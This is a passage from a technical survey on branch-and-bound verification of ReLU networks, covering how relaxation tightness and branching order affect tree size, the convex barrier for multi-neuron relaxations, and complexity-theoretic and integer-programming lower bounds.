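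The best split can also change as a node gets closer to closing. Suppose the shortfall is 7 and the solver can choose between a split with gains of 2 and 5 and one with gains of 3 and 3. Using only the first split takes 11 nodes, and using only the second takes 15. The smallest tree has 9 nodes. It uses the 2-and-5 split everywhere except at one node with a remaining shortfall of 3, where the 3-and-3 split closes both children.

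In a real search, the gains of a split vary from node to node, so the model is only an approximation. Even so, when Le Bodic and Nemhauser added scores based on φ to the solver SCIP, running time and node count both fell by 5% on average on a set of problems with large trees. The 2019 follow-up reports an 11% improvement on newer problems of this kind.

### What happens when the shortfall is halved

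If a tighter relaxation halves the shortfall and leaves the gains unchanged, the minimum number of leaves falls from 2^(G/Δ) to 2^(G/(2Δ)), the square root of the original number. A tree with a million leaves would shrink to about a thousand. The same holds for unequal gains, since φ^(G/2) is the square root of φ^G.

*An Abstract Model for Branch and Cut* (2021) extends Le Bodic and Nemhauser's model to cuts, and at first assumes that branching gains stay the same as the solver adds cuts. A cut that raises the bound by c then divides the number of leaves by about φ^c. The paper proves that if every cut also has the same strength, the smallest tree never needs cuts below the root. This is plausible because a cut helps only the nodes below it, so a cut at the root helps every path. The paper then lets cuts weaken as their number grows. *Sharp Logarithmic Thresholds for Cut Schedules in an Abstract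 Branch-and-Cut Model* (2026) also makes a cut's strength depend on how many cuts precede it on its path. It cites a result by Basu, Conforti, Di Summa and Jiang that a proof combining cuts and branching can be exponentially smaller than a proof using only one of them.

In neural network verification, it is doubtful that splits gain as much under a tighter relaxation, as the assumption of unchanged gains requires. A split raises the bound by removing a neuron's relaxation error. If a tighter relaxation has already removed part of that error, the split has less left to remove.

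Suppose that the gap is R, the margin is m and each split gains Δ. A path then needs about (R − m)/Δ splits. A tighter relaxation that halves every neuron's error also halves both the gap and the gains, so a path needs about

(R/2 − m)/(Δ/2) = (R − 2m)/Δ

splits. Halving the errors therefore has the same effect as doubling the margin. It saves m/Δ splits on each path, which is a lot when the margin is large compared with the gain from one split, and almost nothing when the margin is close to zero.

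### A sum of maxima that no branching order can shorten

The two-input maximum from earlier sections can be repeated to make a network in which these effects are easy to calculate. Take n separate pairs of inputs, (x1, y1) to (xn, yn), all between 0 and 1, and let

f = n + τ − [max(x1, y1) + … + max(xn, yn)].

Each maximum is at most 1, so the true minimum of f is the margin τ. As before, the network computes each maximum as yi + ReLU(xi − yi), and the triangle relaxation allows it to reach 1.5. The pairs share no inputs, so all the maxima can reach 1.5 at once in the linear program, which makes the root's bound τ − n/2.

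Splitting a neuron makes its maximum exact in both children and raises the bound by 0.5. The gain is the same for every neuron, whatever the verifier has already split, so the branching order makes no difference. After k splits the bound is τ − (n − k)/2. With n = 20 and τ = 0.25, the bound first rises above zero after 20 splits. Every path must therefore split all 20 neurons, and the tree has 2^20 leaves, a little over a million. With τ = 2.25, 16 splits are enough, and the tree has 2^16 leaves.

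The multivariate hull makes each maximum exact without splitting, so the bound at the root is τ and the tree has one leaf. An intermediate relaxation halves the errors by replacing the triangle's upper side with two inequalities, each the average of that side and one of the hull's two upper limits. The relaxed maximum is then at most 1.25, and each split tightens the bound by 0.25.

| Margin τ | Root bound, triangle | Leaves, triangle | Root bound, intermediate | Leaves, intermediate | Leaves, hull |
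|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −9.75 | 1,048,576 | −4.75 | 1,048,576 | 1 |
| 2.25 | −7.75 | 65,536 | −2.75 | 4,096 | 1 |
| 5.25 | −4.75 | 1,024 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

At the smallest margin, the intermediate relaxation cuts the shortfall by more than half, but the tree stays the same size because the bound after 19 splits is exactly zero and must be positive. The triangle relaxation has the same root bound of −4.75 when τ is 5.25, but it needs only 1,024 leaves because each split raises the bound twice as much. The root bound is therefore a poor guide to the size of the tree unless one also knows how much each split raises the bound.

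A joint hull of the 20 unstable neurons does not help with this network, because their pre-activations are independent and the joint hull is just the 20 triangles combined. A joint hull is useful when each maximum is replaced by a copy of ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) with its own input x, and f is the sum of the copies plus τ. The triangle's bound is again τ − n/2 and no split raises it by more than 0.5, so with τ = 0.25 a tree that uses the triangle still needs at least 2^20 leaves. A joint hull of the two neurons in each copy proves the property at the root, while the multivariate hull no longer helps.

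### A nested maximum, where the order decides

In other networks, the branching order matters as much as the relaxation. Mao and colleagues use an example that computes the maximum of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, one input at a time. Let y1 = x1, and let each further stage compute

y(i+1) = max(yi, x(i+1)) = x(i+1) + ReLU(yi − x(i+1)).

The output yd is the largest input, and the network has d − 1 unstable neurons. The property to prove is that yd stays below a threshold c. The true maximum of yd is 1, so the property holds for any c above 1.

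The triangle's error grows at each stage. If the relaxation allows yi to reach U, it allows the next stage to reach U + 1/(U + 1). The upper bound is 1.5 for two inputs, 1.9 for three and about 2.24 for four. For a threshold between 1 and 1.5, the triangle can't close the root even with two inputs.

Suppose the verifier splits the neuron nearest the inputs first. Then y2 equals x2 if that neuron is off and x1 if it is on, so each child is the same nested-maximum problem with d − 1 inputs. The number of open nodes doubles at each level of the tree until all d − 1 neurons are fixed, which gives 2^(d−1) leaves.

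Now suppose the verifier starts at the output. If the last neuron is off, the output equals xd, which is at most 1, so the child closes even though the verifier has not split any earlier neurons. If the last neuron is on, the output equals y(d−1), a nested maximum of d − 1 inputs. Each split closes one child and leaves one open, so the finished tree has only d leaves.

No smaller tree is possible with the triangle relaxation. A node closes only when its splits determine which input reaches the output. Until then, an unfixed neuron allows an output of at least 1.5. Any of the d inputs can be the largest, so the tree needs at least one leaf for each.

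| Relaxation and order | Leaves for d inputs | Leaves for 20 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle, splitting from the inputs | 2^(d−1) | 524,288 |
| Triangle, splitting from the output | d | 20 |
| Multivariate hull | 1 | 1 |

The hull closes the root because it limits y2 to 1, which lets it limit y3 to 1, and so on. For this to work, the network must pass on each intermediate maximum as a single number, which an extra always-on ReLU can do. If the verifier instead treats x2 and the first ReLU's output as separate inputs to the next neuron, each ranging independently from 0 to 1, the hull's upper bound for three inputs is 1.5, and the root stays open.

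The output is the better place to start because splitting it lowers the upper bound further in one child. With three inputs, splitting the first neuron lowers the bound from 1.9 to 1.5 in both children, while splitting the second lowers it to 1.5 in one child and 1 in the other. A rule that selects a neuron by computing the bounds of both children would therefore split the second.

For this network, one split can close a child node however large the shortfall is. The largest gain from a split is therefore at least as large as the shortfall, so the counting argument proves only that the tree has at least two leaves.

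### The smallest possible tree never grows

For any particular network and property, there is a smallest finished tree that a relaxation allows. Switching to a relaxation that is at least as tight at every node can't make that tree larger:

1. Take the smallest finished tree for the looser relaxation.
2. Make the same splits in the same places, but compute each bound with the tighter relaxation.
3. Every leaf had a bound above zero before, and its new bound is at least as high. All the leaves therefore still close, and the tree is a valid proof for the tighter relaxation too.

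The tighter relaxation may close some nodes earlier, which lets the verifier remove everything below them. Shah, Dey and Molinaro (2024) make the same observation about integer programs in *Non-Monotonicity of Branching Rules with respect to Linear Relaxations*.

The condition has to hold at every node, and some methods that are usually tighter do not satisfy it. For instance, the multivariate hull without the triangle's inequalities can be looser than the triangle in deeper networks. A tighter relaxation may also give a weaker bound if the solver stops early.

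### Why a verifier may still build a larger tree

A verifier chooses each split with a rule of thumb, so it may not build the smallest tree. The rule usually depends on the solution of the relaxation or on the bounds of the children. Changing the relaxation can therefore change the splits, and the new ones may be worse.

Shah and colleagues prove that this can happen with most of the standard rules for integer programming. Many rules consider only variables with a fractional value in the relaxation's solution, since a variable that is already a whole number seems to need no split. In their example, four variables must each be 0 or 1, and no combination of values satisfies all the constraints. The solver has to prove this by branching.

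With the looser relaxation, only the fourth variable is fractional at the root, so the rule splits on it. One child then needs one more split, the other needs splits on two variables, and the whole tree has 11 nodes. The tighter relaxation removes the point at which the fourth variable was fractional, so the rule never splits on that variable. Instead, it splits on the other three along every path, which produces a tree with 15 nodes.

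The increase can also be exponential. Full strong branching is a slow rule that tries every candidate split, measures how much the bound improves in each child, and chooses the split with the highest score, often the product of the two improvements. It usually produces some of the smallest trees of any known rule. Shah and colleagues apply it to a maximisation problem made of n independent copies of a small problem with two variables, x and y. A shared variable lets one cut tighten all the copies at once.

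| | Without the cut | With the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound per copy (true maximum 6) | 7.9 | 6.75 |
| Score for splitting x | 0.96 | 1.3125 |
| Score for splitting y | 4.37 | 0.8625 |
| Variable that the rule splits first | y | x |
| Nodes in the tree | at most 4n + 1 | at least 6(2^⌊n/9⌋ − 1) |

If the solver splits on y first in a copy, one child needs no further split on that copy, and the other needs only a split on x, which produces two empty children. If it splits on x first, two non-empty subproblems remain even after a further split on y, so the number of non-empty subproblems doubles with each copy. With 180 copies, the solver needs at most 721 nodes without the cut and more than six million with it, even though the cut removes about 60% of the gap.

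To find out how often this happens, Shah and colleagues added cuts to 100 random knapsack problems and to problems from a standard benchmark, then solved them with full strong branching. When the cuts closed only a small part of the gap, the change in tree size was hard to predict, and the tree often grew. When they closed a large part, the tree usually shrank considerably.

These results come from integer programs, not neural networks, so they do not measure how often verifiers are affected. But branching rules for ReLU networks also rely on pre-activation bounds or estimated gains, and there is no general reason to expect their splits to be equally good after the relaxation changes. A slightly tighter bound may therefore produce a larger tree.

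### Partition complexity

Mao and colleagues give a theorem that seems to compare the trees directly. They study P1, which takes the convex hull of all of a layer's inputs and outputs together and is the tightest relaxation that handles one layer at a time. They define the partition complexity of a relaxation as the largest number of leaves that branch-and-bound can produce with it under any branching order. Their branch-and-bound searches for the exact minimum and maximum of the network's output, and it closes a subproblem only when a rule guarantees that its bounds are exact.

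The condition for closing a subproblem depends on the relaxation. With a single-neuron relaxation, a subproblem closes only when every neuron in it is stable. With P1, it closes as soon as the input region and the set of values it produces at each layer are all convex polytopes. The convex hull then adds no points that the network cannot produce, so P1 is exact.

Proposition 5.6 states that the partition complexity of P1 is never higher than that of a single-neuron relaxation. The proof extends one tree into another:

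1. If every neuron in a subproblem is stable, each layer acts as a linear function. It turns convex polytopes into convex polytopes, so P1 can close the subproblem as well.
2. Take any tree that P1 produces. Each node it splits still has an unstable neuron, so the single-neuron method can't have closed that node either and can make the same split.
3. At the leaves of this tree, the single-neuron method may have to continue splitting until all neurons are stable. It ends up with at least as many leaves.
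4. This is true for every P1 tree, including the largest.

The two complexities are equal if, for example, the network has no unstable neurons. They can also be very different. For the nested maximum, P1 needs one leaf and the single-neuron method needs 2^(d−1). Mao and colleagues add that the number of P1's constraints grows only linearly with d in this example, so the running time is polynomial for P1 and exponential for branch-and-bound with DeepPoly. In their discussion, they describe P1's partition complexity as "strictly lower", but their proposition proves only that it is no higher.

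The theorem has limited consequences for practical verifiers because they do not need exact bounds. For example, the verifier in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) stops splitting a subproblem once its lower bound is positive. The triangle relaxation therefore needs only one leaf to verify that 1.6 − max(x1, x2) is positive, even though the partition complexity is 2.

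The stopping rule also doesn't depend on how tight the single-neuron bound is. Interval arithmetic and the triangle relaxation have the same partition complexity on every network, because with either one, branching must continue until all neurons are stable. So we can't use the proposition to work out how much smaller a tree becomes when the bounds improve.

In the nested maximum, the rule removes the advantage of starting at the output. When the last neuron is off, the output is xd and the earlier neurons have no effect on it. The procedure still splits them all because they are unstable, so it produces 2^(d−1) leaves whatever order it splits them in. The general version of branch-and-bound in Bunel and colleagues can find the exact maximum without all these splits, because it records the best value found so far and discards any subproblem whose bound shows that it can't contain a better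 one. Running the network with all inputs at 1 gives an output of 1, and the bound at every leaf of the d-leaf tree is at most 1, so that tree is enough to prove the exact maximum.

The difference looks even larger if we consider only the worst order. With an ordinary stopping rule and a threshold between 1 and 1.5, the triangle needs between d and 2^(d−1) leaves, depending on the order. The sum of independent maxima better supports Mao and colleagues' conclusion that multi-neuron relaxations are worth using in branch-and-bound. P1 also closes the root of that problem, while for small margins the triangle needs exponentially many leaves in every order, even when branching stops as soon as the bound is positive.

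### How much error remains after a split

Tree size depends on the gains from individual splits, so it would be useful to predict those gains. In *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations* (2021), Brendon Anderson (not the Anderson who worked on the multivariate hull), Ma and colleagues study the error that remains after the verifier divides the input region. They maximise a weighted sum of the network's outputs, so their relaxations give upper bounds. Most of their results concern networks with one hidden layer.

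Branch-and-bound relies on three proven facts about splitting a region into parts. The worst bound over the parts is valid for the whole region. It is no worse than the bound without splitting, as long as the pre-activation bounds do not loosen, and it is exact once every neuron is fixed.

A split can still fail to improve the bound. In ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), the linear program assigns the first neuron its true output, so only the second neuron contributes an error. Splitting the second neuron raises the bound to 0, but splitting the first leaves it at −0.5 unless the verifier then recomputes the pre-activation bounds, which makes the second neuron stable too.

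Anderson and colleagues next limit the total error with a sum that has one term for each neuron. In a simplified version, each term is |c|·u, where c is the neuron's weight in the quantity being maximised and u is the upper limit on its pre-activation. The limit on the error can be very loose. For the two-input maximum it is 2, while the actual error is 0.5. One reason is that it adds up each neuron's worst error, although a single input may not produce all of those errors.

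They then look for the neuron whose split lowers this limit the most. For a neuron with a positive weight c, the reduction is

c · |l|/(u − l) · (u − min(D, u)),

where D is an upper limit on how much the pre-activation can change between two points of the input region. (It is the size of the neuron's weight vector multiplied by the diameter of the region.) For a neuron with a negative weight, the reduction is zero.

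However, the paper also assumes that the pre-activation bounds are tight, so some input produces l and another produces u. The pre-activation differs by u − l between these inputs, so D is at least u − l. For an unstable neuron, l is negative, so u − l is more than u. The expression in the last pair of brackets is then u − u, which makes the reduction zero for every such neuron, so the formula can't be used to distinguish a good split from a bad one.

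The score that Anderson and colleagues recommend in practice avoids this problem. They argue that the input region is usually small, so they drop the term that contains D. This leaves c·u·|l|/(u − l), which is the neuron's weight multiplied by the height of its triangle at z = 0. For the two-input maximum, the score is 0.5, exactly the amount the split recovers. In their experiments, branching with this score outperformed filtered smart branching, a leading rule that estimates the gain from each split, on small and medium networks with one hidden layer. The two methods were comparable on large, deep networks. The support for the score is experimental, and Anderson and colleagues leave finding an optimal rule for deep networks as an open problem.

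The paper also analyses semidefinite relaxations of networks with one hidden layer. When the verifier divides one input's range into several parts, making the parts equal minimises a measure of how far the relaxation's solution is from representing an actual input and its outputs.

Suppose that the verifier can split the input region on a fixed number of first-layer neurons. Anderson and colleagues prove that choosing the neurons that give the tightest bound is NP-hard. They show that a method for doing this could also solve the Min-K-Union problem, which is to choose K sets from a given collection so that their union is as small as possible.

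## Can a strong enough relaxation remove the need to branch?

With the triangle relaxation, verifying the sum of independent maxima takes a tree with exponentially many leaves, while a tighter hull proves the property at the root. A relaxation that could do this for every network would remove the need to branch, but Mao and colleagues show that no relaxation covering only part of a network at a time can, even with unlimited computing time. They call this limit the universal convex barrier because it extends the barrier for single-neuron relaxations to multi-neuron ones.

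### The tightest relaxation of one layer at a time

Mao and colleagues count each set of weighted sums and each row of ReLUs as a separate layer. P1, the tightest relaxation that handles one layer at a time, processes the layers in order:

1. Start with the input region, which must be a convex polytope.
2. Take every point that the relaxation so far allows as an input to the next layer, and pair it with the layer's true output.
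3. Add the convex hull of these pairs to the linear program.
4. Use the outputs that the program now allows as the inputs to the following layer, and repeat.

Weighted sums are linear, so their convex hull is exact. P1 is also exact for every network with one hidden layer, because the output is a linear function of the ReLU outputs, and taking the convex hull of a set doesn't change the minimum of a linear function over it. An error can arise only when a second ReLU layer receives points that the first can't produce, so a counterexample needs at least two hidden layers.

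### A bent line and a point beside it

The counterexample has one input, x, between −1 and 1. Its first hidden layer computes

u1 = ReLU(x + 1) and u2 = ReLU(x).

As x rises from −1 to 0, the point (u1, u2) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and as x rises from 0 to 1, it moves on to (2, 1). The points the network can produce therefore form a bent line, whose convex hull is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). The triangle contains (1, 0.5), halfway between the two ends of the line, but no input produces that point.

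The rest of the network penalises distance from (1, 0.5):

f = 2T|u1 − 1| + 2T|u2 − 0.5|.

T can be any positive number, and each absolute value takes two ReLUs. The true minimum of f is T:

- For x below 0, u2 is 0 and the second term equals T, so f = T + 2T|x|.
- For x between 0 and 0.5, the first term is 2Tx and the second is T − 2Tx, so f = T.
- For x above 0.5, f rises and reaches 3T at x = 1.

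P1 gives a lower bound of 0. It builds the hull of each later layer from all the points it still allows, and (1, 0.5) is one of them. The hull must include the layer's true output at that point, so the later constraints cannot exclude the point, and f is 0 there. Subtracting T/2 from f turns this into a verification problem. The property "f stays above zero" then holds with a margin of T/2, but the bound at the root is −T/2.

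For this network, P1 gives a bound of 0, the same as the much simpler triangle relaxation and interval arithmetic. Since x + 1 is never negative, the first neuron is always on and u1 equals x + 1. The only unstable neuron in the first layer is ReLU(x). The point (1, 0.5) comes from the triangle relaxation's usual error, which allows this neuron to output 1/2 when its pre-activation is 0.

Mao and colleagues prove the same result for every convex polytope with more than one point, because the first weighted sum can map any such region onto the interval from −1 to 1. The error T can be arbitrarily large, but its size alone means little, since multiplying a network's output by 1,000 also multiplies its margin by 1,000. They therefore give a second construction in which the error is large compared with the true range of the output. Its first hidden layer computes u1 = ReLU(x) and u2 = ReLU(1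 − x). For every x in this interval, either u1 = 0 or u1 + u2 = 1, so the product u1(u1 + u2 − 1) is always zero. Inside the convex hull of these (u1, u2) points, the product reaches 1/4. A ReLU network can approximate a large multiple of this product as closely as required, so the output range that P1 allows can be wider than the true range by any factor.

### One split repairs the bound

Suppose the verifier splits ReLU(x) in the first network. In the off child, x lies between −1 and 0, and the points (u1, u2) form the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0). In the on child, they form the segment from (1, 0) to (2, 1). A segment is its own convex hull, so neither child allows (1, 0.5).

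In the on child, two ReLUs in the second hidden layer are still unstable, because u2 may be above or below 0.5. They cause no error, because only a weighted sum follows them. Both children have a lower bound of T, and the finished tree has two leaves. The triangle relaxation also gives T in both children, because f adds the ReLU outputs with positive weights and the lower side of each triangle is exact.

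The same repair works for every network, since P1 is exact once all the neurons are stable, and often far fewer splits are enough.

### Hulls that span several layers

A relaxation could instead treat several layers together. Mao and colleagues define P_r as the relaxation that takes the convex hull of r consecutive layers, moves one layer forward, and repeats this up to the output. The relaxation is exact if r is the number of layers in the network. They prove that if r is any smaller fixed fraction of the layers, such as a half or 90%, the relaxation is inexact for some networks.

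The proof inserts identity layers, which pass their inputs on unchanged, between the layers that produce the bent line and the layers that compute the penalty. Ordinary ReLUs can do this because u1 and u2 are never negative. With enough identity layers, no group of r consecutive layers contains layers from both sides of the insertion. The penalty layers then receive information about x only through u1 and u2, and the point (1, 0.5) remains allowed.

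Inserting identity layers makes the network longer, so r grows too. But if r is 90% of the total, each extra layer adds only 0.9 to r, so the number of identity layers eventually exceeds r. The original network has five layers in this count. If the relaxation spans half the layers, seven identity layers are enough, which gives a 12-layer network with r = 6. If it spans 90% of them, it takes 55 identity layers, which gives a 60-layer network with r = 54.

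A verifier could delete the identity layers first, so these networks are not difficult in practice. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for relaxations that cover a fixed part of the network. It doesn't apply to relaxations with constraints that link all the layers at once, so "universal" is a slight overstatement. Mao and colleagues describe one such relaxation, a cutting-plane method by Zhang and co-authors, as a looser version of the hull of the whole network.

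The result extends to activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh, because networks with these functions can approximate the ReLU constructions so closely that the convex hulls hardly change.

### An equivalent network with exact bounds

Deleting identity layers changes the bound without changing the function. Mao and colleagues show that, for any input region, any ReLU network can be rewritten as another ReLU network that gives the same outputs on that region and for which P1 is exact, meaning that it computes the true minimum and maximum.

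Let m and n be the true minimum and maximum of the original output y. The new network passes y through one more step:

c(y) = m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n).

Every output the network can produce lies between m and n, so c leaves it unchanged. If the relaxation allows a value outside this range, c moves it to the nearer end. The difference between the two ReLU outputs is always between 0 and n − m. This condition is linear, so it also holds throughout their joint hull, and the bounds on c(y) are exactly m and n. In the bent-line network, where m = T and n = 3T, the relaxation still allows y = 0, but c maps it to T.

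This is not an algorithm, because writing down c requires knowing m and n, and m is the minimum the verifier has to compute. Guessing m would not help, because if the guess were too high, the new network would no longer match the original, and checking that the two match is the same verification problem.

Mao and colleagues contrast this result with single-neuron relaxations, for which they say it is impossible. For one given input region, that is not correct. The expression

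n − ReLU(n − m − ReLU(y − m))

also leaves every real output unchanged. The inner ReLU is never negative, so the outer one receives at most n − m, and its output lies between 0 and n − m. Interval arithmetic alone then gives the exact bounds m and n. The theorem of Baader and colleagues rules out only a network with exact bounds on every box, and the clipping construction does not provide such a network either. The multivariate hull's exact bounds for the maximum of two numbers show the advantage of tighter relaxations more convincingly, since they don't require the answer beforehand.

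Mao and colleagues report that they formalised all their theoretical results in Lean, a proof assistant that mechanically checks every step of a proof. This greatly reduces the risk of errors in the proofs but doesn't cover informal comparisons in the text.

### Small trees would be short proofs

The barrier applies even to relaxations with unlimited computing time. A second argument applies to relaxations that a computer can handle efficiently, and P1 is not one of them. P1 settles every one-hidden-layer network at the root. However, *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) cites proofs that verification is NP-hard even for very restricted networks of this kind. A fast general method for computing P1's bounds would therefore solve an NP-hard problem.

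The second argument uses two classes of yes-or-no problems. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" answer has one. The question "does the property hold?" is in coNP, because a counterexample proves that the answer is no. (If a counterexample exists, there is also one whose coordinates are short enough to write down, because once the neuron states are fixed, a linear program attains its minimum at a corner of its feasible region.) The question is also coNP-complete, which means every other problem in coNP can be efficiently translated into it.

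Now suppose that some relaxation had both of these properties:

- A checker can confirm the bound at any leaf in polynomial time, for example from a list of multipliers.
- Every true property has a finished tree whose size is at most polynomial in the size of the network.

For each "yes" answer, the tree and the multipliers would then form a short proof that a checker could confirm in polynomial time, which would put verification in NP. Since verification is coNP-complete, every problem in coNP would also be in NP, and the two classes would be equal.

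Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP are different. If they are right, then for every efficiently checkable relaxation, there are true properties whose smallest trees grow faster than any polynomial. A better branching rule can't avoid this, because it can't produce a tree smaller than the smallest one that exists. Cuts, splits of the input region and joint constraints on small groups of neurons can't avoid it either, as long as a checker can confirm them efficiently. The same assumption also rules out an efficiently checkable relaxation that proves every true property at the root, since every tree would then have only one leaf.

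The argument depends on an unproven assumption and doesn't show which networks are difficult. It also doesn't prove that growth is exponential, since a function such as n^(log n) grows faster than every polynomial but much more slowly than 2^n.

### Exponential lower bounds from integer programming

One can prove unconditional exponential lower bounds for a specific relaxation and a specific kind of split, as the sum of independent maxima shows for the triangle relaxation. Researchers in integer programming have proved such bounds for much more powerful methods.

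Verification is itself an integer program if each unstable neuron has an extra variable δ that must be 0 or 1:

- a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z
- a ≤ uδ
- a ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

The neuron is off when δ = 0 and on when δ = 1. If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, eliminating it from the last two inequalities gives a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper side of the triangle. Bunel and colleagues based their family of branch-and-bound verifiers on the integer-programming formulation. Splitting a neuron means fixing its δ, which integer programmers call simple branching. General branching may also split on a combination of variables with whole-number coefficients, for example into one case where a sum is at most 3 and another where it is at least 4.

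Jeroslow (1974) and Chvátal (1980) found integer programs for which every simple branch-and-bound tree is exponentially large. In a small example of the same kind, an odd number n of 0-1 variables must add up to n/2, which is impossible because their sum is a whole number and n/2 is not. But while fewer than n/2 variables are fixed, the others can take fractional values that give the required sum, so the relaxation stays feasible. Every leaf is therefore at least (n + 1)/2 splits deep, and the tree has at least 2^((n+1)/2) leaves. General branching can split on the sum itself, so it needs only one split. The sum is either at most (n − 1)/2 or at least (n + 1)/2, and the relaxation is infeasible in both cases.

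General branching can also require exponential trees. Dadush and Tiwari proved this in 2020, and Dey, Dubey and Molinaro (2021), in *Lower Bounds on the Size of General Branch-and-Bound Trees*, gave a stronger bound with a short proof. They start with the cube of all points whose n coordinates lie between 0 and 1, and add one constraint for each corner, which removes all points near that corner. (The coordinate differences from the corner must add up to at least 1/2.) No corner remains, so the program has no whole-number solution. The proof that any tree needs 2^n leaves has three steps:

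1. Suppose that two different corners both satisfy the branching conditions of a leaf. These conditions are linear, so the midpoint between the corners satisfies them too.
2. At least one coordinate of the midpoint is 1/2, so the midpoint is far enough from every corner to satisfy all the constraints of the program. The relaxation therefore still has a solution at this leaf, and the leaf can't close.
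3. Each leaf of a finished tree can therefore contain at most one corner. Every corner belongs to some leaf, and there are 2^n corners.

The bent-line network defeats P1 for the same reason. A convex set that contains two points must also contain the point halfway between them.

This program has 2^n constraints, so its description is exponentially long. Dey and colleagues also prove exponential lower bounds for packing, set-cover and travelling-salesman problems that likewise have exponentially many constraints. For a travelling-salesman problem with n cities, the bound is 2^(n/16 − 2) nodes. *Lower bound on size of branch-and-bound trees for solving lot-sizing problem* (2021) adds a lower bound for lot-sizing, a production-planning problem.

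Fleming, Pitassi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power and Limitations of Branch and Cut*, prove exponential lower bounds for logical formulas written as systems of inequalities. They treat branching as a proof system and convert branching proofs into proofs that use only cutting planes. If the original proof has size s and its splits use coefficients no larger than c, the converted proof has size at most s(cn)^(log s), where n is the number of variables. Some formulas are known to need exponentially large cutting-plane proofs, so their branching proofs must also be large, provided that the coefficients are not too large. General splits can also simulate most of the cuts that solvers use, so the result bears on branch-and-cut as well. The paper leaves open the case of unrestricted coefficients.

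Neither branching nor cutting is always the better method. *Complexity of branch-and-bound and cutting planes in mixed-integer optimization* (Basu, Conforti and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of each outperforming the other. Its sequel, *Complexity of branch-and-bound and cutting planes in mixed-integer optimization -- II* (2020), shows that the number of variables in each split can have a large effect on tree size. This is relevant to neural networks because splitting one neuron at a time uses the fewest variables possible.

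No published work appears to have extended these lower bounds to ReLU networks, although some may exist. A lower bound for one family of integer programs doesn't automatically apply to another. Dey and colleagues' method for transferring bounds between problems is designed for programs in which every variable is an integer, but verification problems also contain continuous variables. A verifier may also recompute its pre-activation bounds at each node, while the theorems about general branching keep the relaxation fixed and add only the branching conditions.

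### Does random noise make the difficult cases disappear?

The difficult examples have very regular coefficients, but small random changes to those coefficients don't necessarily make the problems easy. Smoothed analysis studies the effect of such changes. An adversary chooses a problem, random noise alters its numbers slightly, and the running time is averaged over the noise. Dey and colleagues added noise to the coefficients of a version of their cube example. With probability very close to 1 for large n, the program still has no solution and every general branch-and-bound tree is still exponentially large.

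Soltanalian's result concerns ReLU networks directly. Every weight and bias receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, about 0.0005, and is then rounded and limited to the range from −2 to 2. If a sound and complete verifier ran in polynomial expected time on the noisy version of every network, then fast randomised algorithms would exist for all problems in NP, which most researchers consider very unlikely. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer.

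The proof starts from logical formulas made of m clauses with three literals each. A literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause is satisfied if at least one of its literals is true. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable and four ReLUs for each clause. Three of them each add 1/3 to the output when their literal is true. The fourth subtracts 1/3 for every true literal after the first, so a satisfied clause adds 1/3 in total and an unsatisfied one adds 0. Soltanalian proves that rounding all the inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so the largest output is one third of the largest number of clauses that can be satisfied at once.

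It is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be true together from formulas in which at most 90% can. The largest output is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second. The property to verify is that the output never exceeds a threshold halfway between these values, so the largest output is at least m/60 (about 0.017m) from the threshold in both cases. On average, the noise can shift the output by less than 0.01m, and the probability that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8). A verifier that was fast on the noisy networks would therefore also distinguish the two kinds of formula quickly.

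The margin has to grow with the network for this to work. Soltanalian compared two families of networks made from up to 128 separate blocks. Every block adds to the margin in the first family, while the margin stays fixed in the second. Soltanalian measured the noise level at which a worst-case bound still guarantees the correct answer half the time. As blocks were added, this level stayed near 0.0011 in the first family but fell from 0.0012 to 0.0000085 in the second. Noise may therefore destroy difficult cases that depend on a small fixed margin.

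Under the same assumption about randomised algorithms, the theorem implies that if branch-and-bound takes polynomial time per node, its expected tree size must grow faster than any polynomial for some choices of the original network. The source is a single-author technical report from July 2026. According to its acknowledgments, language models contributed substantially to exploring and auditing the proof, designing the experiments and drafting the text. The value of each clause is easy to confirm by hand, and an independent solver's results matched the predicted maximum up to rounding error on 18 random formulas. Still, the full theorem calls for more caution than a result that other researchers have checked.

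### Worst cases and trained networks

These lower bounds show that difficult problems exist, but not how often a verifier encounters them. The networks in the proofs contain a bent line with a penalty beside it, dozens of identity layers or an encoded logical formula. There is no obvious reason why training on images would produce such structures. Adding noise to an adversary's network does not make it typical, because the noisy network stays close to the original. Soltanalian states that the theorem does not predict running times for trained networks, and that it does not rule out polynomial-time algorithms when the number of inputs is fixed, few neurons are unstable or training creates suitable margins.

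Integer programming offers a similar contrast. Dey and colleagues cite their earlier proof that simple branch-and-bound trees have polynomial size, with good probability, for certain classes of random integer programs. The coefficients in those programs are entirely random, rather than chosen by an adversary and then slightly perturbed. Trained networks fit neither description, so this result doesn't show that they are easy to verify.

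The number of inputs also matters. *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) relates the amount of computation many exact methods need to the number of activation regions, the parts of the input space on which no neuron changes state. The maximum number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, but Hanin and Rolnick proved an upper bound on the expected number that is exponential only in the smaller of the number of inputs and the number of neurons. For example, with two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, each neuron switches along a line, and 100 lines divide a plane into at most 5,051 regions, far fewer than the 2^100 combinations of neuron states. An image classifier has thousands of inputs, so this kind of bound is far too weak to explain why some of its properties are easy to verify.

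## How much do tighter bounds shrink the trees that verifiers build?

The worst-case theorems don't establish how large the trees are for trained image classifiers, so researchers have to measure them. Running time alone is a poor measure because it depends on both the number of nodes and the time spent on each. De Palma and colleagues, who built the Active Set solver for the multivariate hull, reported both. They ran the same branch-and-bound search with the triangle relaxation and with the hull, and counted the subproblems.

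### One search with two relaxations

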